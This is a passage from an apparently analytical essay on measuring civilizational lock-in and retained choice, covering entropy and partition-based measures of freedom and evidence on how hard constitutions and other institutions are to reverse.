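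He mainly objects to the suggestion that people in a locked-in society cannot escape. He thinks some of the most important cases involve rulers who could change course but never will. A world dictator could give up power or reconsider their values, so in principle many futures would remain open. But the dictator would probably want to entrench their position, and would never have to listen to opposing arguments.

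MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. He considers Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in the best available, but notes that it has no sharp threshold because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable". Under that definition, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

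The two concepts still differ in one respect. If the world permanently adopted one of two equally good languages, the choice would be locked in. But it would not be persistent path-dependence in MacAskill's sense, because it would not affect the value of the future.

### An estimate of how much will be settled this century

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 18%.

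The fraction is MacAskill's personal judgement. His essay describes ways people could gain lasting control of the future, such as ruling without ever dying or settling a star system they can defend against any attacker, but he does not calculate it from these scenarios.

Any such figure also depends on how much better some futures are than others. Suppose extinction, an ordinary future and a flourishing one are equally likely, and worth 0, 1 and 2 units. Settling whether humanity goes extinct would remove 75% of the variance in value on average. If the flourishing future were worth 100 units instead, it would remove only 26%, because most of the variance comes from the difference between the two futures where humanity survives. People who agree about every probability could therefore disagree about how much of the future is still undecided.

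### Measuring lock-in in bits

Shannon entropy measures uncertainty without assigning values to futures. It is the average amount of information that someone would gain by learning which end state occurs:

H = −(sum over end states of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the probability of each end state. Under policy P, each of the eight end states contributes 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, for a total of 3 bits. If the six variants of the world regime count as one end state with a 75% chance, the total is 1.06 bits. Under policy Q, the likely end state contributes about 0.04 and the other three contribute about 0.07 each, for a total of 0.24 bits.

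Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of end states. For P this number is 8, or 2.1 with the variants merged. For Q it is 1.2, although all four of Q's end states remain reachable. A count of "non-trivial" possibilities would give Q either one or four, depending on whether a 1% probability counts as trivial.

This approach has a precedent in *Tipping Points*, where Lamberson and Page (2012) proposed identifying when a social system tips by measuring changes in the probabilities of its future states, including a fall in their entropy.

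Lock-in is a change, so measuring it requires a starting point. Suppose the observer thinks the civilization is equally likely to choose P or Q.

| | Before the choice | After choosing P | After choosing Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states still reachable | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Entropy, all end states separate | 2.62 bits | 3.00 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Entropy, six variants merged | 1.65 bits | 1.06 bits | 0.24 bits |

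Choosing Q lowers entropy sharply whether the variants are counted separately or merged. Choosing P permanently rules out four end states, but it raises entropy if the variants are counted separately, because it also rules out the one end state that had been especially likely. If the variants are merged, choosing P lowers entropy. Whether choosing P counts as a step towards lock-in therefore depends on whether it matters who holds office.

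Entropy can also stay the same when the most likely outcome changes. Suppose a war swaps the probabilities of two of Q's end states, one at 97% and the other at 1%. The entropy is 0.24 bits both before and after. A measure of divergence captures the change by comparing the two sets of probabilities directly. One standard version multiplies each new probability by log₂ of the new probability divided by the old one, then adds the results, which gives 6.3 bits here. Divergence is closer to what MacAskill means by path-dependence, since the war would have changed which outcome was likely without making the future more predictable.

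### A people that is predictable and free

The hardest case for entropy as a measure of lock-in is a free people that reliably chooses well. Suppose Q's likely end state is a democracy, and its other three possible end states are constitutions that a majority could vote to adopt. After long debate, people almost always prefer the democracy. Now suppose the likely end state is the rule of one family, and the other three could come about only through an accident in the palace. Entropy is 0.24 bits in both cases, although the people can choose a different outcome only in the first.

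Better judgement would lower the first people's score. If it made them 99.9% likely to choose the democracy, entropy would fall to 0.01 bits. They could raise it to 2 bits, the maximum for four end states, by rolling a four-sided die instead of voting. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly entrenches somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful one that is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so.

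One can reply by asking what would happen if the people wanted something else. Empowerment distinguishes the voters, who have 2 bits, from the ruling family's subjects, who have 0. If voters got the constitution they chose only 90% of the time, and one of the other three at random otherwise, their empowerment would be 1.37 bits.

In a related distinction, Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that are stable against some causes of change but not others. They think it could be good for an institution to withstand everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A civilization with such an institution would be very stable against coups and accidents but would still respond to its citizens.

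The reply makes choice much harder to measure. Researchers can ask forecasters how likely each end state is, and can at least check the forecasters' record on shorter-term questions, but nobody can observe what would have happened if a population had wanted something it never wanted. Researchers could study whether policy changed in the past when public opinion did, but a government that gives way on taxes might still use force against people who wanted to abolish it.

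Someone must also decide whose wishes to vary. MacAskill's dictator could choose among many futures, but the dictator's subjects had no say. This brings back the question of who has which options, a question Finnveden and colleagues used probabilities to avoid.

A measure based on what would happen if citizens wanted something else could give beings designed to be content the same score as a free people. MacAskill thinks the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse its leader, because somebody would have designed it to. The regime would then need no surveillance or secret police, so there might be nobody to stop the citizens if they somehow wanted a different government.

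Telling the two populations apart requires asking whether anything could lead them to want something else. A strong new argument might change the free people's minds but would not affect the designed population. MacAskill describes a similar case in which a religious zealot alters their own mind so that no evidence could shake their faith. A narrowing range of ideas in public debate could produce a milder version of this. But someone would still have to judge which influences count as good reasons, since drugs and propaganda can change minds too.

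### Unreachable, unlikely and unwanted futures

Some futures are unreachable. For example, nobody can revive a dead language that left no records and make it the world's common language. Others are reachable but unlikely, even if most people want them, as complete nuclear disarmament might be if no state will disarm first. Still others are unlikely only because people don't want them. For example, the citizens of a republic could vote to restore a hereditary monarchy, but they prefer not to.

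Bramson (2008), in *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence*, separates the loss of reachable futures from changes in their probabilities. He models a system as a set of states with transition probabilities between them. Path preclusion occurs when a move reduces the number of states the system can still reach. Path dependence, in his narrower sense, occurs when the odds of the next move depend on how the system reached its present state. Suppose federations are equally likely to survive or break up overall, but those founded by treaty have an 80% chance of surviving. Bramson's score adds the squared differences between the overall probabilities and those for treaty-founded federations, (0.5 − 0.8)² + (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.18. The score is above zero even though both outcomes remain reachable.

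Counting reachable futures leaves out too much, because few social changes reduce the probability of anything to exactly zero. A future with a one-in-a-trillion chance is still reachable in Bramson's sense, although a civilization would be unwise to rely on it. Entropy reflects the fall in probability, but it does not distinguish between futures people can no longer bring about and futures they no longer want to.

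Entropy also barely changes when an unwanted future becomes unreachable. Suppose a city doesn't want trams but has kept its old tram routes clear, and there is a 0.1% chance that it will ever bring trams back. If it then sells the routes for housing and the chance falls to zero, entropy drops by only about 0.01 bits. But if the residents later change their minds, they can no longer have trams.

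## How the choice of measure builds in values

Whether the city that sold its tram routes lost much choice depends on whether a future with trams counts as different from one with more buses. Every measure of retained choice requires answers to questions like this, and critics argue that those answers can only come from someone's values.

### The partition argument

A partition of futures is a rule that says which possible futures count as the same and which as different. The argument against neutral measurement runs as follows:

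1. Any measure of a civilization's choice needs a partition, because nobody can count futures, compare them or give them probabilities without first saying where one ends and the next begins.
2. The facts alone do not single out one partition.
3. Different partitions can reverse the ranking of two policies.
4. Therefore, whoever picks the partition decides which differences between futures matter.

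In the earlier comparison, policy P ranks above policy Q if P's six variants of the world regime count separately, but below Q if they count as one.

Bossert and colleagues accept that anyone who measures diversity must first judge similarity. They suggest relying on objective judgement or social norms, for example by comparing political parties on important issues such as tax, education and defence. But someone has to decide which issues are important. If those were the three chosen, two parties that agreed on them but disagreed about abortion would count as similar.

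In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett argues that every way of dividing up human actions depends on practical interests, so facts cannot settle which set of options offers more freedom. He uses an example from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker, who thought that someone free to become a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than someone free to become a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. If we group careers by their first letter, the ranking reverses, because "pitcher" and "poet" both begin with P. We ignore first letters because they make no difference to our plans.

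He allows that biology may be an exception. Species descend from common ancestors, which gives biologists a reason to group them one way rather than another. But societies borrow laws, religions and technologies from many others at once, so they have no single family tree.

The choice of partition can also hide a restriction. Garnett imagines a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but lets couples choose among many fonts and layouts for the licence. An official who counted each licence design as a separate option could report that citizens had many marriage options.

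### Albania and Britain

The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the best-known example in his essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979). Communist Albania had banned religion and Britain had not, but Albania had far fewer traffic lights. Many believers worship in public only once a week, while traffic lights stop people several times a day. If freedom is just the number of acts that nobody prevents, Albania could be freer than Britain. Taylor took this to show that we judge freedoms by the importance of the purposes they serve.

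Suppose traffic lights stop a Londoner four times a day. An Albanian never has to stop at one, but Albania bars him from the one religious service he would attend each week. If we count individual acts, Britain prevents 28 a week and Albania prevents one. If we instead count kinds of activity that a person cannot pursue at all, Albania prevents one and Britain prevents none, since the Londoner still gets to work.

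Doyle (2020), in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, replies that Taylor miscounted, because religion is a collection of many freedoms. A country that forced everyone to be Amish would restrict their transport, clothing, hairstyles, education and careers at every hour of the day. Doyle adds that if people had to wait at a red light before every step, sometimes for a whole day, Taylor would gladly give up his freedom of religion to escape it. On this view, quantity could explain why religious freedom matters more than freedom from ordinary traffic lights.

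Doyle shows that counting can give the answer most people expect, but he gets it by dividing religion into many freedoms while treating a stop at a traffic light as one lost act. Someone else could divide the stop into everything the driver might have done in that minute. Doyle's division is more sensible because it reflects a view about which restrictions affect people's lives, and this is close to Taylor's argument.

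### Weights, time horizons and baselines

People who agree on a partition can still disagree about how to weight the futures in it. If P's six variants count as one, P has 3 end states and Q has 4, so Q leads when all are weighted equally. Weighting by probability puts P ahead, with an effective number of 2.1 end states to Q's 1.2. Weighting by goodness can give either result. If each federal order is worth 3 and every other end state 1, P leads 7 to 4, but if one of Q's end states is worth 10 instead, Q leads 13 to 7.

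Each way of weighting futures involves a value judgement. With equal weights, a future with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 97% chance. With probability weights, a future that is unlikely only because most people dislike it counts for little, so a minority could lose the future it hopes for with hardly any effect on the score. Weighting by goodness requires people to agree on which futures are good, but many of them wanted to keep options open because they could not agree.

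The time horizon matters too. Suppose a fast-growth policy leaves 12 ways of life available after 50 years but only 3 after 300 years, because it uses up resources. A slower policy leaves 8 after 50 years and 9 after 300. The fast policy ranks higher at 50 years but lower at 300. Adding the counts for both dates puts the slow policy ahead by 17 to 15, but if the weight given to each count falls by 1% per year of delay, the fast policy leads by 7.4 to 5.3. Whoever sets the discount rate therefore decides how much the choices of later generations matter compared with ours.

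We also need a baseline to say how much choice a civilization "retains". Suppose a colonised people could have organised its society in 20 ways in 1850 and can now do so in 5, and a new policy would leave 4. The policy preserves 80% of today's options but only 20% of those from 1850. Choosing today as the baseline means accepting the earlier losses as settled.

Anyone choosing a measure must also decide whether the cause of a loss matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that many philosophers think only other people can make someone unfree. On this view, a person behind a door locked by somebody else is unfree to leave, while a person trapped by a snowdrift is merely unable to. The economist Friedrich Hayek also required the obstacle to be intentional, so a recession could reduce people's options without making them less free. Critics reply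 that the distinction between unfreedom and inability has no principled basis and may reflect ideological bias. For a civilization, the distinction determines whether a volcanic winter that ends farming counts as a loss. It should count in a measure of reachable futures, but someone judging a government's record may have good reason to leave it out.

### Terrible options

If a measure of future choice counts extinction as one more reachable future, building a doomsday machine could raise a civilization's score. Almost everyone would exclude extinction for this reason. People would disagree about whether to exclude other futures, such as a world without religion, which some would consider terrible and others an improvement.

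Whether a bad option does harm depends partly on who or what chooses. Barberà and colleagues compare a menu containing only a good option with one that adds a worse option. The addition does no harm if the agent chooses, but it makes the menu worse if chance does. A doomsday machine could go off by accident, so a civilization should treat a menu that includes one as at least partly a lottery.

Garnett gives several reasons for valuing liberties whose worth we doubt. Our judgements may be mistaken, people learn from one another's experiments, and living by one's own values is part of a good life. These reasons support keeping many futures that we currently dislike, but not extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it or correct it. Garnett also quotes the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who points out that people's judgements about which freedoms matter very often prove right, so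 we need not avoid making them just because we could be wrong. These points make it easy to defend excluding a short list of catastrophes, although doing so is still a value judgement.

### Whose options count

Heitzig and Potham include only humans in their score. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argued for considering animals too in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* (2015). Suppose draining a wetland for a new city gives people ten more ways to live and leaves the wading birds with nowhere to go. A measure limited to humans records only a gain. Including the birds would require deciding what counts as an option for an animal that cannot compare futures, and how much a bird's options matter relative to a person's.

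Digital minds could affect the score even more. Suppose 8 billion people share the world with 80 billion running copies of one program. If every copy counts as a person, humans make up 9% of the population, and a small gain for each copy could outweigh a large loss for each human. If identical copies count as one individual, they hardly affect the total. If the program has no experiences, perhaps it should not count at all. The measure therefore has to specify who counts as a separate chooser, as well as which futures count as different, and knowing exactly how the software works may not tell us how to count the copies.

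The result can depend on whether we score individuals or groups. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a worker may be free to escape the working class by starting a business, but only because most other workers don't. Suppose a town has 100 workers and enough customers for five new businesses. If we score the workers one at a time, each has a way out, although 95 must stay. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, and a measure that scores only individuals would miss it.

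### Measuring freedom without judging the options

The philosopher Ian Carter holds that we can measure freedom without evaluating what people are free to do. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) explains his reasoning. A newly released prisoner is glad to be free to do things in general, without having any particular one in mind. People whose aims may change also have a reason to want freedom before they know how they will use it. Carter therefore thinks that freedom is valuable as such, and that weighting each option by its importance would measure something else.

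Carter starts from a formula by Hillel Steiner, in which a person's freedom is F/(F + U). F is the number of acts nobody prevents the person from doing, and U is the number somebody prevents. The result depends on how we count acts. When a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window, we can describe the same act as moving the arm, putting it outside the car or signalling. If a person can do three acts and others prevent a fourth, the score is 3/4. If we count the prevented act three times, once for each of three descriptions, the score falls to 3/6.

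Carter avoids this problem by counting each bodily movement once, however many descriptions it has. He gives a movement more weight the more space and time its foreseeable effects occupy. If I can start an avalanche by clapping and you cannot, being able to clap adds more to my freedom than to yours. Overlapping effects count only once, so Carter expects similar options to add little. For example, a second brand of washing powder mostly lets people wash the same clothes in the same way.

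The economist Robert Sugden asked why we should measure change from the perspective of physics instead of biology or art. Carter answered that he has value-based reasons for choosing physics, including the importance of autonomy and progress, but that the measure itself does not imply that any way of life is better than another. Garnett thinks this answer is broadly right.

Physical size is a poor guide to variety. Garnett compares a wine list of fifty different varieties with a list of fifty merlots. The first list is clearly more diverse, but drinking any of these wines has much the same physical effects. Cote adds that measuring freedom by physical size is hardly usable for particular freedoms. To measure freedom of speech, researchers would have to estimate the physical consequences of everything a person could say.

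The problem is worse for a civilization. Deciding whether to dismantle a moon affects far more matter than deciding whether women may vote, so the decision about the moon would probably count for more. Carter could reply that voting changes what people build and where they live over the following centuries. The score would then depend on forecasts that nobody can make, and the vote would still count only for the matter it moved. Carter's measure doesn't favor any religion or political party, but it includes a judgment about which differences are large.

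Others allow some evaluation from the start. In *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation* (2019), Garnett defends a measure that combines the value of particular liberties with their variety and number. He includes number because judgements of variety depend on one way of dividing up the world, which may be the wrong one. But counting also requires dividing up the world, as P's six variants show. In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (2025), Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs use each individual's own preferences about the diversity of options. This avoids imposing one person's view on everyone, but a score for a whole civilization would still have to combine the views of people who disagree.

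### Nested option sets and incomplete rankings

Some comparisons do not depend on the partition. If one option set contains everything in another and more, any measure that never lowers a set's score for having extra options ranks the larger set at least as high. This is true of simple counts, similarity groups and attribute scores, but not of entropy, which can rise even when a choice rules out end states, as happened with the choice of P.

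Real policies rarely leave nested option sets. Twelve end states can form 4,095 option sets, and only about 6% of the pairs are nested. With twenty end states, the share falls to 0.6%. Governments do not choose option sets at random, but keeping one option open usually takes resources that another option needs. A country that spends a million dollars a year on a seed bank keeps the futures that need those seeds and gives up the ones in which it spent the money on a clinic. Its option set contains the one it would have had without the seed bank only if we ignore the million dollars. Few people would object to ignoring that sum, but doing so is again a judgement about which differences matter.

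A more ambitious reply is to try many partitions and keep only the rankings that hold under all of them. This would leave P and Q unranked relative to each other. Suppose a third policy, R, leads to two end states unlike any of the others. P leads to more end states than R whether its variants count separately (8 to 2) or are merged (3 to 2), and Q leads to more than R either way (4 to 2). We could then say both P and Q preserve more choice than R, even though neither leads to R's end states.

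This works only if we limit the partitions. There are 190,899,322 ways to divide the fourteen end states of P, Q and R into groups. Some put all of P's end states in one group and each of R's in its own, so R scores 2 and P scores 1. Someone might choose such a partition if they think that all human rule is much the same, and that R could lead to rule by either of two very different kinds of machine. In general, if we allow every partition and count groups, one set is sure to score at least as high as another only if it contains the other or the other has just one option. Someone therefore has to decide which partitions are reasonable.

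An incomplete ranking still requires less agreement than choosing a single partition, and it can support useful conclusions. The European Liberal Forum's *Liberal Read 19 Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) quotes Berlin's judgement in 1958 that the average Swede was a good deal freer than the average citizen of Spain or Albania. Sweden would come out ahead under most partitions that reflect how people live, although counting traffic lights could reverse the result. An incomplete ranking is less useful for close decisions, which are often the ones governments most want help with.

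### Possible goals and fair procedures

Averaging over many possible goals avoids deciding which goals are good, but it still requires a list of goals and choices about discounting and inequality. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world satisfy at least one goal on the list. A list with a single goal that every state satisfies would meet this requirement, but would give everyone a score of 0 bits in every situation.

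Heitzig and Potham hope to derive their list of human goals from what large language models have learned about people's goals in general. This would limit the influence of any one designer, but the list would favour goals that people have already written about. Sugden argued that measures based on what people might normally want are biased against individuality and originality. His objection is especially serious for a civilization, which keeps options open partly for people who will want things nobody has thought of yet.

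Choosing the measure through a fair procedure gives people a reason to accept the values in it, but does not remove those values. A randomly selected citizens' assembly, for example, might decide which differences between futures matter, which would give the people affected some say. But someone would first have to decide who is eligible, which partitions the assembly considers and how it votes. Majority voting may also fail to produce a ranking. If three equal groups rank the policies P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, two-thirds prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P. Future people and animals could not take part. The assembly could revise its partition every ten years, but then a change in the score might reflect only the new partition.

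### How far the objection reaches

The partition argument rules out a value-neutral measure of which policy preserves more choice, but it does not show that all measures are equally arbitrary. We can reject a partition by first letters because they make no difference to anyone's life, and a count of traffic lights because a short delay barely changes people's plans.

Garnett also points out that some value judgements are much less controversial than others. Two people may disagree completely about abortion and still agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of the same contraceptive. It is harder to agree on how different two futures are. A nationalist may see a world without their nation as fundamentally different from one with it, while a cosmopolitan may see only a change of borders.

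Cote compares measuring freedom with measuring inflation. Economists disagree about inflation because people buy different goods whose prices rise at different rates, but they agree that they are measuring how much prices rise. But disagreements about measuring freedom are often about what freedom is. People can still give reasons for their positions. For example, someone who wants to merge P's six variants would have to show that the possible rulers would govern in much the same way, and that the people living under them would see little difference.

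## Measuring how hard institutions are to reverse

The probability, time and cost of undoing an institution depend on who is trying and how much support they have. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor big changes to the political system* describes two amendments to the US Constitution that took very different amounts of time, although both needed approval from Congress and three-quarters of the states. The one that set the voting age at 18 took less than six months in 1971, while one on congressional pay took nearly two centuries.

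An institution may last because people like it, so its lifespan alone doesn't show how hard it is to reverse. Researchers often study lifespans because they are easier to observe than reversibility. The chance that an institution ends in a given year is roughly the chance that people seriously try to end it, multiplied by the chance that they succeed. Suppose a popular public library faces a serious attempt to close it in 1% of years, and such attempts succeed 90% of the time. A ruling family's monopoly on salt faces a serious attempt to end it in 30% of years, but only 3% of attempts succeed. Each has a 0.9% chance of ending per year, so both have the same life expectancy, even though an attempt to close the library is 30 times as likely to succeed.

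### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton identified 792 constitutions across nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force. They counted a change as a replacement if the country did not follow the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as an amendment if it did.

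An average lifespan calculated only from constitutions that have ended would be too low, because it would leave out the long-lived ones still in force. The researchers therefore used event-history analysis, which counts a constitution still in force after 40 years as lasting at least 40 years. They estimated that half of constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% reach 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe and 12.4 in Latin America.

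They also estimated how a constitution's design affects its survival. Approval by a referendum or an elected convention made constitutions last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships. Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. They argue that leaders who find the constitution in their way are more likely to discard it if it is hard to amend.

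The Local, a news site, reports a paper in which Ginsburg and Melton attribute the 200-year survival of Norway's constitution to how easily it can be amended. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100 years. If they are right, a constitution's long life can be a sign of flexibility, and judging reversibility by age would wrongly place Norway's among the hardest to change.

Short-lived constitutions can also make institutions look easier to reverse than they are. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards while its government remained authoritarian. Chile, by contrast, became a democracy but kept the constitution of its former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, with heavy amendments.

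### Constant and falling hazards

The hazard rate is the probability that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Two hypothetical patterns show why it matters whether this rate changes with age. Both fit the finding that half of constitutions end by age 18.

In the first case, the hazard is always 3.8% a year, so the chance of surviving any 100 years is 0.962¹⁰⁰, or about 2%, however old the constitution is. In the second case, the hazard is 1/(age + 19), so it starts at 5.3% and falls to 1.4% at age 50. The chance of surviving the first n years is 18/19 × 19/20 × … × (n + 17)/(n + 18), which simplifies to 18/(n + 18).

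| Present age | Chance of another century, constant hazard | Chance of another century, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| New | 2% | 15% |
| 50 years | 2% | 40% |
| 200 years | 2% | 69% |

The two patterns are much harder to tell apart over shorter periods. The constant hazard implies that 15% of constitutions last 50 years, and the falling hazard implies 26%. Elkins and colleagues estimate 19%, although another passage in the same paper gives 25%.

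One study of constitutions concluded that the risk of replacement mostly declines with age, though it peaks at about 10 and 35 years. The study included too few constitutions older than 50 years to show much about them. Even very old constitutions can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

The evidence from their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, is inconsistent. I-CONnect's blog post about it, *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), describes a yearly hazard with a single peak of about 2.7% at age 15, falling to 2% by age 50. If the hazard never exceeded 2.7%, at least 59% of constitutions would last more than 19 years, but the publisher's summary gives 19 years as the median lifespan. Forecasts for the next century based on these curves therefore deserve little confidence.

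### Scoring amendment rules

Another approach scores the hurdles to amendment in a constitution's text and ignores lifespan. The political scientist Donald Lutz developed the best-known index of this kind in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994). He examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 US states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. His index gives points to each step in the amendment procedure and adds them up.

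Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) assigns 0.5 points for approval by a simple majority in a single-chamber legislature. A three-fifths majority in both houses of a two-chamber legislature earns 1.25 points and a referendum adds 1.5, so a country that requires both the legislative vote and the referendum gets 2.75. If a constitution offers several routes to amendment, Pew scores the easiest one.

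Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* ranks the Federated States of Micronesia's constitution as the hardest to amend, with a score of 6.00, followed by the United States' at 5.10. Germany scores 1.60, Norway 0.80, and Malta and Slovakia 0.65 each. Pew decided against counting amendments per year because some countries rewrite the whole text at once, and others put many changes into a single amendment.

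Other indices use different features. Arend Lijphart, for example, sorted countries into four groups by the size of the majority that an amendment needs. The political scientist George Tsebelis reviews these indices in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* and finds that many of them agree poorly. His own index correlates at 0.62 with Lutz's but only 0.23 with Lijphart's, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

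He suggests that the indices disagree because constitution-writers use large majorities and multiple approvals as substitutes for each other. Among countries where only one body must approve an amendment, 89% require a majority of at least two-thirds, compared with 52% of those where three bodies must approve. A country can therefore rank as flexible on an index based on majorities and as rigid on one based on the number of bodies.

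### Rules and political culture

Even a perfectly accurate score of how hard a constitution's text makes it to amend might not predict how often people amend it. Belgium and Japan both score 3.10 on Pew's list. Japan did not amend its constitution in the 75 years after it took effect in 1947, while Belgium has amended its own repeatedly since 1970 to turn a unitary state into a federation.

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton studied 790 constitutions and found no statistically significant effect of amendment rules on how often countries amended them. "Amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, was a better predictor. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

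This result makes the earlier finding about lifespan less certain. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated ease of amendment from the same kind of rules. If those rules barely affect how often countries amend their constitutions, it is unclear why they should have such a large effect on how long those constitutions last.

The measure of culture also has problems. Countries often keep their amendment rules when they replace a constitution, so the previous constitution's amendment rate may partly reflect those rules. The rate can also be based on a very short period. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the United States has a "fossilized" culture by this measure because nobody amended the Articles of Confederation, which lasted less than a decade. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, instead used general indices of national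 culture for up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They found more amendments in individualistic societies and fewer in societies that dislike uncertainty.

Tsebelis replies that researchers have looked for the wrong relationship. Rigid constitutions should all have low amendment rates because strict rules prevent amendments, while flexible ones should vary widely because people may not want to make the amendments that lenient rules permit. He tested this on 103 democracies with a method that estimates both the average amendment rate and the spread. He also asked experts on each country to rate how important its amendments were.

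On his index of amendment difficulty, most democracies score between 0.5 and 1.75. His estimates imply that a country at 0.5 amends its constitution in about 37% of years and a country at 1.5 in about 7%. For amendments that transform some area of the constitution, the figures are about 6% and well under 1%. Amendment rules therefore seem to matter, at least in democracies and for large changes. A high score is some evidence that an institution is hard to reverse, but one with a low score may still be hard to reverse for reasons other than the constitution's text.

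### Agencies, programmes and treaties

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, examined US federal agencies created after the Second World War. They found that the risk of termination rose during an agency's first years and then fell. They argue that this happened because politicians need time to learn how well a new agency performs, and the agencies that survive this period have usually built up a good reputation.

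*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracks almost every domestic programme that the US government created between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to end when the sitting Congress differed politically from the one that created it. Survival therefore depended partly on whether a programme's supporters kept winning elections, which has little to do with how hard the programme was to abolish.

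Treaties are easier to study in one respect, because many state how a country can leave and how much notice it must give. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945. But when one country leaves, the treaty usually stays in force for the others, so the count shows that individual members can leave but is much weaker evidence of whether the world could undo a treaty that all countries have built their laws around.

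### Why reversal can get harder with age

The economist Brian Arthur described one mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Under increasing returns, each person who adopts something makes it more valuable to others. An early lead can then become permanent, even for an inferior technology.

A law can become harder to replace as it spreads, because the places that use it may have to agree to switch together. Suppose an old commercial code is worth 10 to each town that uses it, plus 1 for every town using it, because shared rules make trade easier. A better code is worth 15 plus 1 for every user. If two towns use the old code, each gets 12 and would get 16 by switching alone. If 20 towns use it, each gets 30 and would get only 16 by switching alone, so none will, although each would get 35 if they all switched together.

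The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to path dependence. Laws bind everyone, so people often cannot try an alternative on their own, and a group that gains power can use it to change the rules in its favour.

Sunk costs can have a similar effect. Money already spent should not influence a decision, but the equipment and skills it paid for remain useful, while an alternative would have to start from nothing. Beneficiaries also organise to defend a programme. One that pays 1,000 firms $1 million each a year costs 100 million taxpayers $10 each a year. The firms have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any taxpayers will campaign against the programme to save $10.

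Age can also make an institution easier to remove, because people have less reason to defend rules that no longer matter to them. Elkins and colleagues point out that Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

A falling hazard rate does not prove that institutions become harder to reverse as they age, because fragile ones tend to be replaced sooner. Suppose half of all constitutions have a constant 10% chance of being replaced each year and the other half a constant 1% chance. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 50 years, only 0.5% of the first group remain, compared with 61% of the second, so the average has fallen to 1.1% even though no constitution became harder to replace. To show that reversal gets harder, researchers would need to follow the same institution and find that similar attempts to reverse it succeed less often as it ages.

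### What happened when people tried

Past attempts to reverse institutions are a better test of reversibility than how long the institutions lasted. For each attempt, researchers can record whether it succeeded, how long it took and what it cost. Lifespan also counts the years when nobody wanted a change, so lifespan alone doesn't distinguish a library that nobody tried to close from a salt monopoly that survived attempts to abolish it.

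To measure how hard an institution is to change by how often attempts succeed, a researcher first has to decide what counts as an attempt. According to Pew Research Center, members of Congress have introduced more than 12,000 proposals to amend the US Constitution, and 27 have become amendments, a success rate of about 0.2%. But many proposals never had much backing or repeated earlier ones. In the past decade, members introduced 52 on congressional term limits.

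An institution's survival despite majority opposition is better evidence that it is hard to reverse than its age is. In every poll that Pew lists from 2000 to 2024, a majority of Americans wanted the winner of the popular vote to become president, yet the Electoral College remains.

The test also has a selection problem, because people are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. Suppose a country has 100 unpopular laws. Half are easy to repeal, with attempts succeeding 80% of the time, and half are hard, with attempts succeeding 5% of the time. If opponents challenge 40 of the easy laws and 5 of the hard ones, they will win about 72% of their attempts. If they challenged all 100, they would win about 43%. Pew's polling suggests that this kind of discouragement is common. In 2025, 77% of Americans said their political system needed major changes or complete reform, but only 27% were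 confident that such changes could happen.

Presidential term limits show the same problem. Elkins and colleagues describe how Getúlio Vargas, who could not stand again in 1938, declared Brazil's constitution void in 1937 and replaced it. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina removed their limits by amendment. Presidents in Mexico had respected the one-term limit in the 1917 constitution, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to its great legitimacy. Counting only attempts to escape term limits would leave out Mexico, where the limit was strongest, and make term limits look weaker than they are.

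Researchers can reduce this bias by studying attempts whose timing does not depend on the chance of success. Several US states, for example, must ask voters at fixed intervals whether to hold a constitutional convention. Researchers can also record cases where polls show that people wanted a change that nobody attempted. Neither method helps much with dictatorships, where attempts are dangerous and people may hide what they want from pollsters.

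### Constitutions enforced by AI

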